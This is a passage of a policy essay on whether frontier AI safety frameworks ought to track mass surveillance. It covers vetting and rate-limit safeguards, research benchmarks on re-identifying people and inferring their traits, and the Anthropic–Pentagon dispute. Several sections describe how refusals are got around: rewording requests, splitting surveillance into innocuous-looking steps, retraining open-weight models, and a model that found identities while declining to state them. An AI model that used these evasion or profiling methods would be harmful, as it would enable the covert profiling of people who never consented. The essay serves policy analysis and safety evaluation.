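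OpenAI handles hacking in much the same way. In April 2026 it added tiers to its vetting programme for security work, so that users who complete more verification get more powerful tools. Some partners had complained that earlier models refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, which it rates at the Critical level. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Both attackers and the people who have to fix the flaws would want those exploits. OpenAI first gave the model to a small number of approved customers because of fears about misuse,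 according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

This does hinder legitimate users. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI warned that its automatic monitoring might affect security professionals while the company adjusted it. So restricting some useful work hasn't been enough reason to leave a risk out of a framework.

The third premise is therefore wrong as stated. A better version, which is much harder to dismiss, is that the safeguards that make biology and hacking manageable wouldn't work for surveillance.

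### Which safeguards would carry over

OpenAI's framework describes three claims a developer can make to show that it has misuse under control: users can't get dangerous help out of the model (robustness), the developer will catch those who do before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale (usage monitoring), or the people it gives access to won't use the model that way (trust-based access).

Safeguards are easiest to make robust when they have something specific to block. Anthropic uses classifiers against chemical and biological weapons and plans to extend its protections to more uses as models become able to help invent new weapons, but the subject stays fairly narrow. OpenAI lists training data filtering and unlearning as ways to remove particular dangerous knowledge. A developer could perhaps leave out papers on making viruses more transmissible and still sell a good model.

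Surveillance has no comparable body of knowledge to remove. A model that couldn't work out that a phone spends every night at its owner's home, or that someone reading about chemotherapy side effects may have cancer, would be a poor assistant for almost anyone. Classifiers would have similar trouble judging single requests, because a courier company, a mountain rescue team and the agency might all ask for a summary of where a phone had been.

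A classifier could instead look for a combination of features, such as repeated requests to infer the politics of identifiable people. Several developers already ban some inferences of this kind in their usage policies, so it is possible to define the category. Such a classifier would catch a careless agency, but not one that asked only for neutral summaries.

Monitoring should carry over better, because mass surveillance takes a great many requests, which are easy to count, whereas a few good answers might be enough to help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's examples of safeguards include monitoring aggregate patterns of use, setting different rate limits for different customers, and stopping banned users from opening new accounts at scale. If a developer limited ordinary accounts to 1,000 personal profiles a day, a journalist with a leaked client list would hardly notice, but the agency would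 need 27 years to get through 10 million people on one account. Banks and hospitals also handle records on that scale, so they would need exemptions, and the developer would have to decide who else deserved one.

The developer also has to be able to see what customers are doing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI may limit its more permissive cybersecurity models when it can't see how they are used, especially under zero data retention, where it keeps no copy of a customer's requests. A developer could adopt the same rule for bulk profiling, but an intelligence agency would probably refuse to let a company keep its requests, and the developer would then have to drop the rule or lose the customer.

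### A customer who would pass the checks

Vetting is the main safeguard for OpenAI's specialist biology model, but it would be the hardest safeguard to transfer to surveillance. An organisation that wants fuller help with biology from OpenAI's standard models has to meet the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. These include a verifiable identity, a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a promise to report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. The terms make sense for a university, which has no wish to release a pathogen itself, so the most likely threats are impostors and rogue employees.

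OpenAI could easily verify that the agency is genuine, and profiling people may well be its official mission. The agency's internal controls might stop a clerk from looking up his ex-wife, but they wouldn't protect the 10 million people, because the harm comes from staff following their director's orders. Good management could therefore make the agency more dangerous.

OpenAI has mostly been widening governments' access to its dual-use models. In May 2026 it extended access to its biology model to US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). It is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access to cyber tools for government agencies and essential services with limited resources (International Business Times). Both decisions are reasonable if governments are mainly defenders against the threat, but in the case of surveillance a government may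 itself be the threat.

Hacking also has a test of permission that surveillance lacks. OpenAI checks whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and authority for a security test usually comes from the owner of the computer system. The nearest equivalent for surveillance would be consent from the person being watched, or a judge's order. The agency has neither, and would cite its own legal powers instead.

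Vetting can still help. Government bodies can get GPT-Rosalind-5.5 only for approved purposes such as biosecurity and preparing for public-health emergencies. A developer could write a similar list for bulk analysis of personal records, perhaps including detecting tax fraud and tracking disease, and require independent oversight for anything else. But OpenAI says in *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* that it doesn't expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and a state has far more power than a private firm to conceal what it is doing.

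Surveillance therefore differs from biology in that there is little specific knowledge to block, and the worst user may be a lawful and fully verified customer. Both differences make the risk harder to reduce once a model has the capability, but neither is a good reason to avoid finding out whether it does. A developer that expects its vetting to fail against governments has more reason to know what the models it sells them can do.

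### What agencies already buy

The agency's purchase of location and browsing records is realistic. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that US agencies, including the Department of Defense, have bought such data from brokers, who repackage information from advertising markets and other commercial tracking. Senator Ron Wyden has named the Internal Revenue Service, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and Customs and Border Protection among the other buyers. Agencies can use the data to find terrorists, criminals and foreign adversaries, but civil rights groups object that the agencies also collect information on Americans without a warrant.

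Bang and Gallagher also describe a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The report found that the agencies considered data they bought "publicly available information", which they could acquire and analyse without a search warrant. It warned that the data could reveal intimate details of people's behaviour and social connections, and that officials could misuse it to pry into private lives.

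This is good evidence that agencies buy the data and that officials know it is sensitive, but much weaker evidence of what agencies do with it afterwards. Bang and Gallagher don't describe an agency that ranks a whole population by political loyalty, so that part of the example remains hypothetical.

### Whether the outcome is "net new"

Under OpenAI's "net new" criterion, an outcome only has to be new "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Something that some people could already do in 2021 can therefore qualify if AI makes it possible for others, or makes it much larger or cheaper. This weakens the argument a developer could make that surveillance fails the criterion because agencies already have the data and analyse it.

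OpenAI's own High thresholds require only a significant increase in an existing risk, while it reserves Critical for threats with no ready precedent. The High level for biology concerns helping novices make known pathogens, which experts could already make in 2021. In cybersecurity, one risk OpenAI lists at the High level is a greater volume of existing kinds of attack. So the long history of government spying isn't enough reason to leave surveillance out. It also wouldn't help to object that an older language model could do the same work, because OpenAI's baseline is a world without frontier AI. That objection is serious under the EU code.

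There is still a good case that models add little to surveillance, because police and federal agencies had a lot of surveillance technology before they had chatbots. *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* (Strover, 2026) cites federal statistics on police departments in US cities with more than a million residents. In 2020, 46% of these departments used facial recognition. About 77% use software to predict crime, and 92% analyse social networks in investigations. Only about ten US cities are that large, so the percentages describe very few departments, though they serve many millions of people. Strover adds that the Department of Homeland Security uses a product called Webloc to identify and track phones.

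The agency's records also suit older software, because location and browsing histories are mostly tables of times, coordinates and web addresses. US political campaigns scored millions of voters by their likely party support well before 2021, and a few competent statisticians could probably have ranked the agency's 10 million people similarly, at least crudely.

The opposing argument is that a score doesn't replace reading someone's file. An official who learns that a woman ranks 4,112th still doesn't know why. Somebody has to go through her records to find out whether she organises protests or just lives beside the route, and until recently that took an analyst's time. Older software was also much worse at interpreting messages and posts, where people express opinions.

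Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of this argument in February 2026, when he wrote that powerful AI can assemble scattered and individually harmless data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". This is a developer's view about surveillance itself, and it implies that the models' capability matters as well as the customer's intentions. However, Amodei was defending his company's position in a contract dispute and offered no measurement. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told Bang and Gallagher that AI had upended the old limits on reviewing huge sets of data. She also said that mass surveillance would be impossible today without AI, which is too strong, because the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans before 2013. That example doesn't refute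 her point about review, since collecting records is different from reading them.

If the agency wanted profiles of 10 million people, analysts would cost $500 million, at an hour per profile and $50 an hour. A model that could process each person's records for 10 cents would cost $1 million. Both prices are guesses, but the model would still cost far less if either were wrong by a factor of ten.

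However, the agency might not need 10 million profiles. It could use older software to rank everyone and have its fifty analysts read only the top 100,000 files, which would take them a year. That may be enough for a government that only wants to find its most active critics, and a frontier model would then save money without changing the outcome much. The model makes a bigger difference to a government that wants a readable file on everybody, including people whose doubts are too faint for a crude score to detect, because no agency with fifty analysts could have produced those files in 2021.

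OpenAI's criterion applies to the severe harm, though, not to the files. A developer would also need to explain plausibly how, compared with a crude list and a year of reading, 10 million readable files would lead to many more detentions or some other severe harm.

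## The argument that surveillance capability is hard to measure

A developer that can plausibly explain how readable files lead to detentions would still need a way to test its models. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can "construct or adopt" tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A defender of the current frameworks could argue that no test of surveillance capability would meet this standard, because the harm depends on what data an agency holds and what its officials do with the results. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't give this reason for leaving surveillance out, so it is an outsider's inference, though a natural one given OpenAI's criteria.

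The criterion requires OpenAI to measure only a capability, not the harm itself, and the test doesn't have to exist yet if the company could build it. For biology, OpenAI tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, though finding them is several steps removed from causing an epidemic. A comparable test for surveillance would need tasks with known answers and a comparison with what people could do using the tools of 2021. Its designers would also need some reason to think that a higher score means more potential for severe harm.

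Researchers have fairly thoroughly tested how well models link records and infer traits, two of the skills that the agency with records on 10 million people needs. They have also tested how well models can tell where someone took a photograph, a skill that would be more useful to a stalker than to this agency.

### Inferring traits from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) tested whether language models could infer personal traits from ordinary online comments. It gave nine models 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked them to guess eight traits, including age, income, location and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The smallest Llama 2 model scored 51% and the largest 66%, so the skill seems to grow with model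 size. This matters under the EU code, where a developer could argue that surveillance isn't specific to the most capable models.

Staab and colleagues didn't know the true traits of the people in their sample. They read the profiles, labelled them by hand and kept the labels they were fairly sure of, then counted GPT-4's answers as correct when they matched those labels. If a forty-year-old wrote like a student, the researchers and GPT-4 could both have guessed too young, and GPT-4's wrong answer would have been marked correct. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal these traits. The eight traits didn't include political opinion, which the agency cares about most.

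Later work has improved the systems more than the data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which a group of cooperating AI agents extracted traits from pseudonymous accounts with a reported accuracy of 85–92%. But *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that some profiling systems rely on curated data, while people's real activity is noisy and often unrelated to their traits. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a lack of real-world datasets for this kind of research.

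Researchers have begun to study other parts of the problem. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) examines what a model can infer from the advertisements a person is shown, which resemble a browsing record more than Reddit comments do. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests 12 models for over-inference, which means attributing traits to users without enough evidence. A developer would want to measure this too, because an agency could act on a wrongly inferred trait as readily as on a correct one.

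### Re-identifying people

Re-identification means working out who is behind an anonymous record or account. It is easier to test than trait inference because a researcher can remove the names from identified records or accounts and see whether a model can restore them.

Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and for each profile the system had to find the right account among about 89,000. In a harder test, they split Reddit users' comments about films by forum and tried to match the two halves. For comparison, they adapted a statistical method that researchers had used in the 2000s to identify people in a set of anonymous Netflix ratings.

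Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reused the Netflix ratings in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave a model a few of one person's ratings, with some errors added, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records.

| Experiment | What the system had to match | Older method | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts | 0.1% | 45.1% |
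| Lermen and colleagues | Comments about films in different Reddit forums | 0% | 2.8% |
| Ko and colleagues | Two film ratings to a full record | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% |
| Ko and colleagues | Eight film ratings to a full record | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% |

The first two rows give the share of people the system found when 99% of the matches it proposed were correct. The last two are simple success rates for GPT-5. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method when it had only two ratings.

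These results suggest that a language model helps most with free text, where the older method found almost nobody, and least with tables that have plenty of entries per person, because the older method is already nearly perfect on them. The agency's location records are tables of this kind. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which four points in time and space singled out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. So a frontier model would probably add little to the agency's ability to link location records, but it would add much more if the agency also had people's posts and messages.

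Browsing records lie in between. Ko and colleagues gave a model with web access 40 search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006. The model named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. This one-in-four rate cannot be generalized to all search histories, because the researchers had picked ones that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests.

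The most recent test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), is probably the easiest for a developer to reuse. It uses 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work, each based on a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity. Of the 15 model configurations tested, the best five named the right person in 47.0–48.3% of interviews. Three open-weight models named the right person in 15–28% without searching the web, apparently from what they had learned in training.

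Newer models score higher on this test. In Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews, each of which at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) named 42.0% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) named 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The difference may be partly because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was released. Wen and Li want developers to explicitly test for re-identification as part of safety testing before release. They have withheld the transcripts to prevent misuse, but are designing a service that would let researchers run the test under controlled access.

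Results can also vary greatly between datasets. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tests whether a chatbot company could recognise who wrote anonymous prompts, using over 175,000 conversations from more than 25,000 users. The system re-identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in a set of coding sessions, but for only about 10% in a set of general conversations. Both figures are for a false acceptance rate of 10%, which would be very high for a police force.

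### Locating photographs

Researchers can objectively check a guess about where a photograph was taken, because a phone can record the location. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs around California, including staged selfies and pictures of homes. They compared 13 models with 268 people who had no special skill at the task. California law treats a location as precise if it is accurate to within 1,850 feet (about 560 metres). Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was that close for 19.7% of the photographs and GPT-5's for 17.4%, compared with 6.0% for the human guessers.

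*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models could locate 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre of the true location and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents per photograph. GPT-5 mini placed 17.0% and 48.4% within the same distances.

These scores depend on how precise the answer must be and what other information the model gets. On a set of Korean photographs, the best model in *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) placed 3.5% within 100 metres of where they were taken, using the image alone. With a revealing caption, the best models placed more than 45% within a kilometre.

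A developer could use these tests to decide whether a new model makes stalking easier. They are a poor measure of mass surveillance, because an agency that has bought people's location histories doesn't need to guess where they took their photographs.

### Refusal is a different measurement

Developers have tested some privacy-related behaviour outside their frameworks, but these tests can measure refusals rather than capability. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, OpenAI reported that it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. In 2024, it tested whether GPT-4o would refuse to identify speakers from their voices. These are useful checks on a product, but a capability threshold depends on what a model could do if somebody got around the refusals.

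A model's overall score can greatly understate its ability if it often fails to answer. Luo and colleagues got a usable answer from GPT-4o for only 13% of their photographs. Its precise-location score over the whole set was 6.0%, no better than the human guessers', but when it did answer, half its guesses were within 400 metres. The photographs it answered may have been easier, but that can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4o answered most of the others when the researchers reworded the request.

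Similarly, when Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on their sample of 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell to zero. Yet in 62% of the interviews, Gemini's searches still turned up the name of the person it then declined to identify. Gemini would have scored perfectly on a refusal test even though it kept most of its ability to find people.

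Refusals are also less of an obstacle to a government than to a stalker. Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models, which an agency could run on its own computers and retrain. A company might relax refusals for a government customer under contract. An agency can also divide the work into requests that no model would have an obvious reason to refuse. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting re-identification because their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which look harmless separately.

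### From a score to mass surveillance

The people in these experiments aren't typical. Lermen and colleagues could check their answers in the LinkedIn test because their subjects had openly linked two accounts, and such people are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. The Reddit test didn't need linked accounts, but two halves of one person's account are probably more alike than a public account and a secret one. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real, anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published and could verify only 43 matches (3.4%), while the best models scored 48% on the synthetic interviews. They used a different model for the real interviews, and there may have been correct matches they couldn't verify, but the gap still shows how much benchmark results can differ from results on real people.

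The experiments are also much smaller than the agency's project. In the LinkedIn test, Lermen and colleagues found 68% of people when there were 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% when there were 89,000, with 90% of the proposed matches correct. They extrapolated that they would find 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, which implies about 36% with 10 million. If the agency tried to match all 10 million people at these rates, it would identify 3.6 million correctly and 400,000 wrongly. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that everyone has an account to find and that the trend continues far beyond the data.

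Cost may be easier to extrapolate than accuracy. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile to have an AI agent search the web for the person behind it. At those prices, 10 million profiles would cost $10 million to $40 million, a lot for a stalker but affordable for many governments.

Ethics limits what researchers can test. To measure how well a model finds critics of a government, they would ideally need a large set of real people with their private records and true political opinions. Such a dataset would itself identify the critics a government agency wants to find, and a leak could endanger everyone in it. Lermen and colleagues chose not to test their method on truly anonymous Hacker News or Reddit users, and Staab and colleagues didn't release their labelled profiles.

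Measuring biological risk poses a similar problem, because nobody can ethically ask novices to make a pathogen and count how many succeed. Developers use safer substitutes, and they could do the same for surveillance. A developer could create a synthetic city of 100,000 people, including 200 protest organisers, with realistic location histories, browsing records and messages. One team of analysts would look for the organisers with software from 2021, and a second team would have the same software and the new model. The developer could compare how many organisers each team found, how many people it wrongly identified and how many hours it took.

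Such a test would also address the problem that surveillance depends on data the state already holds. Both teams would have the same records, so any difference in their results would come from the model. The developer could repeat the test with location data alone and then with messages added, to see which kinds of records make the model dangerous. A remaining concern is that synthetic people may be more predictable than real ones.

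The relationship between accuracy and harm is a harder problem. A low score is reassuring for a model asked about pathogens, because bad advice probably produces no weapon, but a model that is bad at identifying a government's opponents still produces a list that officials may act on. In Xinjiang the authorities treated using too much electricity as suspicious, which suggests that a state can do enormous harm with poor predictions. Accuracy alone therefore wouldn't "closely track" the potential for harm. Cost and speed might track it better, because they determine how many people a government can profile, but nobody knows how many more detentions would follow if profiles became ten times cheaper.

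The strongest version of the measurement argument is that researchers can't yet say what score would make mass repression significantly more likely. They can measure surveillance skills, and they can probably measure how much a model adds to them.

### Whether developers apply the standard evenly

Developers accept a good deal of measurement uncertainty for risks they do track. OpenAI has a single category for biological and chemical weapons, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. A model's level for chemical weapons can therefore depend on its results on biological tests. That may be a sensible use of limited time, but it tracks the potential for a chemical attack fairly loosely.

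OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement also requires judgment. The company can test a model on engineering tasks, but someone still has to decide what score means the model is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant.

Anthropic relies on judgment even more openly. It doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive, and its threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. In Anthropic's example of doubling, models that would normally become the equivalent of 9 times bigger in a given period would instead become the equivalent of 81 times bigger. To apply this threshold, the company must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and decide whether it is "plausible" that automation caused much of the difference. Anthropic adds that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might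 also make sense.

Estimating how much faster analysts find 200 people in a synthetic city doesn't look harder than judging whether a model has crossed a threshold for AI research. A developer could reply that it tolerates vague thresholds for AI research because the stakes are so high, and that a lesser risk needs better evidence before it justifies costly safeguards. That is a reasonable position, but the developer would then be leaving surveillance out because the risk is less severe, not because it is hard to measure.

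OpenAI also has Research Categories for severe risks that it can't yet measure rigorously. It commits to improving the threat models for these risks and developing better tests, so under its own rules, being hard to measure is a reason to study a risk.

Anthropic has also shown that a developer can name a risk before testing for it. Its policy lists fields such as energy and robotics that the company doesn't yet evaluate, so readers can see which dangers Anthropic has in mind and which of them it isn't yet measuring.

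The difficulty of measuring surveillance capability justifies not setting a numerical threshold for mass surveillance yet, because any score a developer chose today would be close to arbitrary. It doesn't justify leaving the subject out of a framework altogether or putting off tests of re-identification from free text, for which researchers already have known answers, an older method to compare against, and results that differ clearly between models.

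## The argument from political sensitivity

The arguments from scale, dual use and measurement all concern surveillance itself. A more cynical hypothesis is that developers avoid naming surveillance as a severe risk because governments conduct it, buy the developers' models and help shape their frameworks.

The argument from political sensitivity is mostly an inference by outsiders. A company that left out surveillance and privacy risks for political reasons would have good reason not to say so, so the lack of an admission is weak evidence either way. The closest reported remarks concern military work in general. Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes a transcript, reviewed by CNBC, of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, speaking to staff in March 2026 about military operations. He told them that they might approve of one strike and oppose another, but they "don't get to weigh in on that".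 Altman was explaining who decides how the military uses a model. His remark shows deference to a customer, but it doesn't show that this deference affected which risks OpenAI tracks.

### How governments could influence the list

Governments are customers of frontier AI developers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

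The US government also has a way to influence at least one framework. When OpenAI chooses which risks to track, it may take feedback from the government and its partners, as well as from academics, independent experts and industry bodies. But nothing in its framework indicates that officials asked the company to leave surveillance out.

Political sensitivity also shapes the frameworks more subtly, through the Frontier Model Forum's preference for risks that governments generally acknowledge. Governments broadly agree about the risks of weapons and cyberattacks but not about which surveillance is legitimate. A developer that tracked mass surveillance as a risk would therefore have to decide whose programmes are harmful, and some might belong to its customers.

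Legislators have also protected governments' freedom to act. California's law on catastrophic AI risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for national security. These exclusions fit the hypothesis, but they are evidence of legislators' priorities, not developers' motives.

Hacking counts against this hypothesis. Governments hack, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, yet OpenAI and Google both have thresholds for cyberattack. Government involvement alone therefore doesn't keep a risk out of the frameworks. A supporter of the hypothesis could answer that governments also fear criminals and foreign hackers, so they want developers to track cyberattack risks. On this view, they have less reason to want mass surveillance tracked, because the government best placed to profile a population is usually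 its own.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the best evidence about what happens when a developer limits government surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in August 2026, mostly from undisputed facts.

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers. The usage policy for this work was looser than Anthropic's commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance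 while the limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, so other developers would face the same demand.

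Between December and March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". In a 15 January email, Amodei said the proposed limits were based on the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

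Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reported on the emails after the court released them and concluded that the fight was over guardrails, not access. In the emails, Amodei based his case partly on what the models can do and how they fail, which is the kind of claim frontier safety frameworks exist to assess. Anthropic told a customer that its model's abilities made a use dangerous, but it had no threshold for those abilities.

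Amodei made the case publicly too, in a January essay where he called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

On 24 February he met Hegseth, who called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth still gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on a national security system. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

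Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He conceded that some of the surveillance he opposed might be legal, but argued that this was only because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI.

The disagreement may have been narrower than "mass surveillance" suggests. Bang and Gallagher cite a New York Times report that Anthropic had agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind much of the agency's eavesdropping, but refused to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans. If that report is right, the two sides disagreed over something very close to the hypothetical agency's project.

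About an hour before the deadline on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal designation letter that same day.

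### What other developers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI's deal for classified work ties its limit on domestic surveillance to applicable law. xAI had reportedly accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, and Google reportedly agreed to a similar one in April. Google's agreement reportedly includes a statement that its models aren't intended for domestic mass surveillance, but gives the company no veto over lawful operations.

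A restriction that rules out only illegal uses is no stricter than the law. If the agency with records on 10 million people were American and had bought the records legally, an "all lawful uses" clause would probably let it process them with a model, and OpenAI's terms might too.

Bang and Gallagher report that Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amodei and the heads of three rival companies after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. He asked whether they prohibit government customers from using their products to analyse commercial data such as location and web browsing. A company could truthfully say that it bans mass surveillance and still allow this kind of analysis.

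Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They filed in a personal capacity, so the brief isn't evidence of their employers' views, but it suggests that the subject isn't taboo inside those companies.

### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

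| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Temporarily blocked the government's actions in March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026, largely for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
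| Central reason | The government retaliated against public criticism | Restrictions built into Claude could make it unreliable for military work |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising them. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier, but could not punish Anthropic so broadly for its views.

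The appeals court was more deferential from the start. In its April order, excerpted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court found that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war.

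ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the September ruling, in which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't bar the company from the rest of the federal government.

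On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The request appears to be still pending in December 2026.

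### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon holds that an elected government and the law should set the limits on surveillance, and that a company shouldn't add its own. This argument is serious because Amodei was not elected, and a company that can forbid a lawful programme it dislikes could also forbid one that most voters want.

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael also objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. This would be impractical, because a commander can hardly wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar point for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that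 a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limit would not have prevented anything the military wanted to do, and the Pentagon probably fought it so hard because it objected to the principle of a supplier's veto. But Parnell's assurance covers only surveillance that is already illegal. US agencies buy commercial data on Americans without a warrant and consider this lawful, so his statement and Amodei's fear could both be correct.

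Some of the Pentagon's critics agree with it that companies should not set these rules. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) opposes both military surveillance and a system in which "closed-door contract negotiations" decide how much of it people face. EFF blames Congress for failing to pass privacy safeguards. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what should happen until Congress acts. The Pentagon would let agencies do whatever current law allows, while Anthropic would allow less because the law is out of date.

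Political sensitivity is not an argument against measuring what a model can do. A developer could test whether a new model makes population-wide profiling much cheaper, give the results to Congress and the Pentagon, and leave decisions about the model's use to them. Legislators who want to update privacy law would probably find the results useful. The Pentagon's objection would apply only if the developer also restricted a lawful government use.

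### What the dispute implies about frameworks

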